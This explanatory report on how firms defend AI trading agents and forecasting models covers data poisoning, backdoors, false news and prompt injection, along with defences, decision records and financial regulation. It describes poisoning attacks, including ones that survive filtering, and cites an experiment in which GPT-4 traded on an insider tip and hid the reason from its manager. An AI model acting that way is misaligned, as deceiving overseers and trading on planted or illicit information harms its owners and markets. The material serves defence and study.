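Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. A firm can store each file's supplier, arrival time and cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single digit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a basic version for training data, in which publishers post hashes and developers check their downloads against them. This would expose a price file that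 someone edited after publication, but not figures that were false from the start or accurate records of staged activity, such as the paper mill's electricity use.

Dated copies also prevent some honest mistakes. If a vendor deletes a bankrupt company from its price history, a firm that kept the original download can still train on that company's prices. The main drawback is the storage the copies require.

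Access control limits who can change the data. To avoid the open access that the SEC described at Two Sigma, a firm can require a second person to approve any change to labels, training data or parameters, and log both names. This slows research a little and doesn't stop outsiders from shaping the data by trading, publishing or buying.

Comparing independent feeds catches errors that enter at one vendor. Suppose three vendors report closing prices of $50.00, $50.02 and $55.00. A firm that uses the middle value gets $50.02, and no single vendor can push that value outside the range of the other two. With only two feeds, the firm can see that they disagree but not which one is wrong. Extra feeds cost money, and they add nothing if all the vendors copy the same source. Comparing feeds also won't reveal that someone moved a price with real orders, because the feeds will all report the same price.

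Firms can also look for suspect labels. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, compared each training example with the examples most similar to it and gave it the label that most of them had. In tests on tumours, handwritten digits and spam, an attacker who flipped 20 percent of the labels multiplied a simple classifier's error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively, and relabelling brought the error back to about its original level. Relabelling slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack, and it needed a small trusted dataset for tuning.

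Changing each label to match the majority of similar examples works when similar examples usually have the same label, which is true of handwritten digits but hardly of share prices. If prices rise after 52 of 100 similar days, the majority label is almost no evidence about any one day, and the method would change nearly half of the accurate labels. Recalculating price labels from a trusted price history is simpler. Comparing neighbours makes more sense for labels that people assign, such as whether an article is good news for a company.

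### Limiting the influence of one record

The earlier regression example forecast tomorrow's return as b times today's. Two false records among 100 clean ones changed b from 0.10 to −0.27.

Clipping replaces any value beyond a set limit with the limit itself. If the firm caps every return at 2 percent, each false record adds 4 to the sum of squares instead of 25, and subtracts 4 from the sum of products instead of 25. With two false records, b is (10 − 8)/(100 + 8), or about 0.02. The firm still follows the trend, but a third false record would make b negative and reverse the rule. For a neural network, developers can instead cap how far any one example moves the weights in an update.

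Trimming fits the line, drops the records with the largest errors, and repeats until the set of kept records stops changing. Jagielski and colleagues' TRIM is a well-known version. When b is −0.27, the two false records have errors of about 3.7 points and no true record has an error above 1.3, so dropping the two worst records restores b to 0.10.

The table shows b with each method. Trimming removes two records in the first two rows and 50 in the third.

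| Training file | No protection | Clipping at 2% | Trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clean records | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Plus 2 false records of +5% then −5% | −0.27 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Plus 50 false records of +1% then −1% | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.90 |

In the last row, trimming does more harm than the attack. The 50 false records look exactly like genuine ones and pull the line towards themselves. As a result, the largest errors are on the 55 true records in which the price moved the same way on both days, and trimming removes 50 of them.

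Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that trimming fails on large attacks for this reason. In one of their synthetic examples, TRIM began to miss false records when about 24 percent of the file was false, even though the researchers had supplied the number of false records, which a real firm wouldn't know. Their own method, BayesClean, estimates how uncertain each prediction is and rejects records that lie too far outside the expected range. It did better than most other methods when more than 20 to 30 percent of records were false, and about as well against small, conspicuous attacks.

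Clipping and trimming can also remove the examples an agent most needs to learn from. In a file of 1 percent moves, a real 6 percent fall looks like an error, but an agent that never sees one won't learn how to trade after it. Having a person check unusual records is safer than deleting them automatically, although it takes staff time.

### Separate models that vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising false records. They divide the training data among many models and let the models vote. Suppose 34 of 50 models vote to buy and 16 vote to sell. If each record reaches only one model, eight altered records can change at most eight votes, and "buy" still wins by 26 to 24. A ninth could produce a tie. In general, the result is safe as long as

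number of models affected < (winning votes − losing votes) / 2

The guarantee holds whatever the altered records contain and however much the attacker knows, but the number of altered records it covers depends on how the firm assigns records to models. Levine and Feizi's basic method assigns each record by its content, so altering a record can remove it from one model's data and add it to another's. Each alteration can then affect two models, and the same vote withstands only four altered records. If the firm assigns records by a fixed property, such as their date, the vote can still withstand eight.

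This defense lowers accuracy because each model trains on little data. On a standard set of 50,000 photos in ten categories, 50 models were right 56 percent of the time individually and 70 percent of the time when they voted. With 250 models, the vote was right only 56 percent of the time. For half of the test photos, the 50-model vote was correct and provably safe against nine added or removed records.

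Splitting the data would probably weaken a trading firm's models more. Ten years of trading gives each of 50 models about 50 days of data, far too few to learn a rule that is right on 52 days in 100. Models that vote almost at random will typically split about 28 to 22, and a result that close is guaranteed to withstand only two altered records. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the winning vote is right.

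Price forecasters create another problem because their training examples overlap. Suppose a model reads 30 daily prices and forecasts the price 14 days later, much as the Google network did. One altered price appears in the inputs of 30 examples. If the firm assigns the examples to 50 models in turn, that price reaches at least 30 models and could overturn the 34–16 vote by itself.

The firm restores the condition by cutting its price history into blocks of consecutive days, training one model on each, and discarding any example that crosses a boundary. Each example covers 44 days, from its first price to its outcome. The table shows the effect on a history of 2,500 days, which would give a single model 2,457 examples.

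| Models | Days per block | Examples per model | Corrupted blocks that a unanimous vote withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7 | 24 |
| 10 | 250 | 207 | 4 |
| 5 | 500 | 457 | 2 |

With 50 blocks, the firm loses 86 percent of its examples. Five or ten blocks are more realistic, but they give much less protection.

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) analyses a defence in which each model trains on several consecutive periods. If each model covers n periods, an attack that lasts τ periods reaches at most τ + n − 1 models. With two months per model, an attack from May to July reaches four models, those for April–May, May–June, June–July and July–August. This limit holds however many false records the attacker adds in those three months.

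Training models on separate blocks of dates and having them vote protects an agent only if the attacker can't falsify the dates. A vendor that rewrites its whole price history could corrupt every block, so a firm should train on the copies it received at the time. Models trained on old blocks also vote as if the market hadn't changed since then. An attacker can still defeat the vote by poisoning the data for long enough to affect half of the models.

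### Attackers who know the defence

NIST advises developers to test new defences with attacks designed to defeat them. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a defence against backdoors in forecasting models. The main tests used traffic, weather and electricity-transformer data. The attacker altered 30 percent of the series at 3 percent of the time points, inserting a trigger followed by a false continuation.

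The researchers first tried 13 existing defences designed for classifiers. Methods that removed suspicious examples hardly helped, because most of the series in each example were clean. Methods that looked for unusual training errors failed too, partly because overlapping windows made clean and poisoned examples hard to tell apart. Three methods that checked live inputs did little better than guessing and made forecasting 4 to 100 times slower. The methods that gave partial protection needed verified clean data.

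TimeGuard evaluates each series separately. Nguyen and colleagues prove, for a simplified forecaster, that a backdoor works best when the poisoned examples closely resemble one another. Their method therefore first trains on examples that differ from their neighbours, then gradually adds others.

The table shows the results on traffic data. A larger distance from the attacker's target means better protection.

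| Attack and defence | Distance from the attacker's target | Error on ordinary forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, no defence | 14.2 | 17.6 |
| Standard attack, best older defence | 22.4 | 19.0 |
| Standard attack, TimeGuard | 39.3 | 18.0 |
| Adapted attack, no defence | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Adapted attack, TimeGuard | 30.6 | 18.4 |

The adapted attacker made the poisoned examples less alike, which weakened the defence but didn't defeat it. TimeGuard increased training time by 58 percent. According to the paper's abstract, ordinary forecast error rose by no more than 5 percent. That is true of the traffic data, but on the transformer data the error rose by 14 percent under the same standard attack, and TimeGuard protected barely better than the best older method. In a market, the method might also set aside many genuine examples from calm periods, when one week looks much like another.

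For language models, the evidence is mixed. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests a defence on models that summarise text, with 10 percent of their training data poisoned. Its filter found 90.4 percent of the poisoned examples in the standard test, but only 73.8 percent when the attacker made them less conspicuous. A second check, on the finished model, still detected every poisoned model. The check's average score was 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5, so a slightly stronger attack might escape detection.

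*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-poisoning attack based on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. The attack survived all 11 defences the researchers tried on the training data, including having another model paraphrase every example. The poison couldn't be filtered out even by someone who knew exactly how it had been planted. A firm that fine-tunes a model on purchased text therefore can't rely on cleaning the text. Draganov and colleagues recommend also inspecting the model's internal workings and auditing it after training.

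Average results can also hide weak points. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that some decisions are much easier to poison than others, and that a model trained on clean data is enough to predict which. A trading firm could use this to find the shares most vulnerable to poisoning and check their data first. But Zeng and colleagues note that researchers have tested many financial defences only on simplified benchmarks.

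### False alarms and second sources

Suppose one item in 1,000 in an agent's news feed is false, and a detector flags 95 percent of false items and 5 percent of true ones. Out of 100,000 items, it flags 95 of the 100 false ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 true ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged items, or 1.9 percent, are false. An agent that discarded every flagged item would lose 5 percent of the true ones.

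The same detector is much more useful if the firm applies it only to reports that would cause a trade. False reports should be more common among these, because attackers want to cause trades. If one in 20 of these reports is false, half of the alarms are correct. The firm can also respond to an alarm by looking for confirmation instead of discarding the report.

Corroboration means requiring independent confirmation of a claim before acting on it. It stops a false report that appears in only one place, but not one that trusted outlets repeat, like the 2025 tariff headline. Software should therefore count original sources instead of outlets, since ten articles based on the same post are one source. A company filing or a notice from the exchange is better evidence than another article. Comparing a report with past prices or using a team of agents can help, as described earlier, but neither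 can confirm that a reported event, such as an arrest, took place.

Waiting for confirmation has a price. Suppose an agent gains $1 a share by trading immediately on a true report, but only 40 cents by waiting five minutes, because the price has already moved. Trading on a false report costs $5 a share. If a fraction q of reports is false, the average results are:

trading immediately: (1 − q) × $1 − q × $5
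waiting: (1 − q) × $0.40

Waiting for confirmation is better if more than about 11 percent of the reports are false, assuming that false reports are never confirmed. A customer who adjusts a portfolio once a month loses almost nothing by waiting, while a fund that competes on speed could lose most of its profit.

Notes in an agent's memory need the same treatment. If each note keeps an expiry date and a link to its source, the agent can check the claim again before trading on it weeks later.

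### Limits outside the model

Some false reports will reach the model, so a firm also needs limits that apply regardless of the model's output. NIST suggests that designers assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model processes untrusted text. Ordinary software between the model and the broker can reject orders that are too large or that fall outside the owner's instructions.

Ren and colleagues describe one such design, Authority-Inference Separation. The agent can only propose an order in a fixed format. A separate program checks the agent's identity, its permissions and any required approvals, then issues a single-use code for that exact trade. In a small test with 36 attempts to trigger unauthorised actions, an agent with direct access accepted all 36, and an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. The separated design, which enforces the rules in software, accepted none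 and still allowed all eight valid orders.

This design could also stop the agent from acting on a false memory of the user's approval, as long as the program checks its own list of approvals. It can't stop a bad trade that the agent has permission to make. For that, a firm needs limits on losses and position sizes. In the simulations described earlier, halting an agent after a sharp fall worked much better than forcing it to sell.

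### Decision records

When an agent loses money, its own explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and usually hid the real reason from its manager. A reviewer therefore needs records the agent can't change. Ren and colleagues list five elements of such a record: the inputs and when they arrived, the agent's stated reasoning, the purpose behind each order, the model's version and settings, and any human approval. None of the studies they reviewed recorded all five.

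In their hypothetical Nvidia case, an altered headline led to two purchases. With full records, a reviewer could trace the loss back to the stored belief and the headline, and find that the original news feed never carried that headline. The reviewer could then trace the belief forward to both purchases, without touching an unrelated bond trade from Day 4. The broker's statement would also show 2,800 shares instead of the 3,000 in the agent's books, because part of the second order never filled.

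Rerunning a decision with and without the suspect input can show whether that input mattered. One rerun isn't enough, because a model's decision can change even when its inputs don't. In a study cited by Ren and colleagues, the most advanced models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96 percent of the time. Smaller models were almost perfectly consistent but only 20 to 42 percent accurate.

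Keeping such records takes up storage and creates a new collection of sensitive information. But a firm that reviews only losing trades will miss the many successful attacks that cause no loss.

### Monitoring and rollback

Profit is a slow warning, because luck can hide a fault for years. A firm can get a faster one by keeping a fixed set of past market situations and comparing the model's decisions on them after each retraining. It should compare the new model with much older versions as well as the last one. If each weekly retraining changes a different 1 percent of the decisions, each weekly comparison shows only a 1 percent change, but a comparison over 20 weeks shows 20 percent. Real market changes also alter decisions, so a person has to work out the cause. This test won't reveal a backdoor unless the set includes its trigger.

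Rollback means returning the agent to a version from before the damage. Suppose false records began arriving on March 1 and the firm finds them on June 1. The firm stops the agent, restores the last model from before March 1, and deletes any memories based on the false records. It then retrains the restored model on the data without those records, because that model has missed three months of market change.

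The work needed to recover from bad data depends on how the firm trains its models. If it trains from scratch every night, it can remove the false records and retrain once. If each update starts from the previous model, every version since March 1 is suspect, and the firm has to repeat three months of updates. If it trains separate models on separate blocks of time, it needs to replace only those trained on the affected months. All of this requires saved models, dated copies of the data, and a reliable estimate of when the attack began. A customer of an outside AI company can usually only clear the agent's memory and switch models.

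### What the rules require

In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that give customers access. Their systems must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself. These checks would stop a misled agent from placing a very large order, but they don't test whether the news behind an order is true. Each 300-share order in the simulated crash, for example, could have looked normal.

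The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, require investment firms to test algorithms before use, check orders before sending them, monitor trading in real time and keep records. Firms also need a "kill" function to cancel their unfilled orders. According to Ren and colleagues, the EU's markets regulator stated in February 2026 that a firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others. Neither RTS 6 nor the SEC rule mentions data poisoning, and neither covers shopping agents or a retailer's pricing software.

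Supervisors differ in which AI systems their guidance on models covers. U.S. bank regulators replaced their main guidance in April 2026, but the new version excludes generative AI and AI agents. Britain's principles cover AI models that inform business decisions, and Canada's will from May 2027. U.S. brokers must also protect electronic records against undetected changes, but Ren and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't settle whether an agent's prompts and memories count as records.

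Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses the problem most directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection against data poisoning and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Those that keep learning must also limit the risk that their biased outputs distort their later learning. The Act's high-risk uses include judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. Ren and colleagues note that algorithmic trading isn't included. Ordinary pricing, advertising and shopping agents aren't either.

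Article 15 doesn't apply yet, even to the uses it covers. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Other laws target people who mislead the market. The U.S. bans spoofing, though whether an order counts as spoofing depends on the trader's intent. U.S. fraud rules and the EU's Market Abuse Regulation also prohibit spreading false information to manipulate share prices.

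Intent is hard to establish when a manipulated agent places an order. Suppose an outsider plants text that makes a customer's agent place large orders and cancel them. The outsider meant to mislead the market, but the orders came from the account of a customer who did not. The law doesn't treat the software as having intent. Prosecutors might charge the outsider with fraud, if they can find that person, and a regulator might penalise a firm for weak controls.

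The U.S. futures regulator interprets the spoofing ban as requiring more than recklessness, so an owner who only ignored warning signs might not be liable for spoofing. Under the broader EU regulation, orders can count as manipulation if they are likely to give misleading signals, although criminal charges generally require intent. The same question of intent arises when a trading algorithm learns to spoof without anyone's encouragement. Decision records can help investigators determine whether the orders followed planted text, the owner's instructions or neither.
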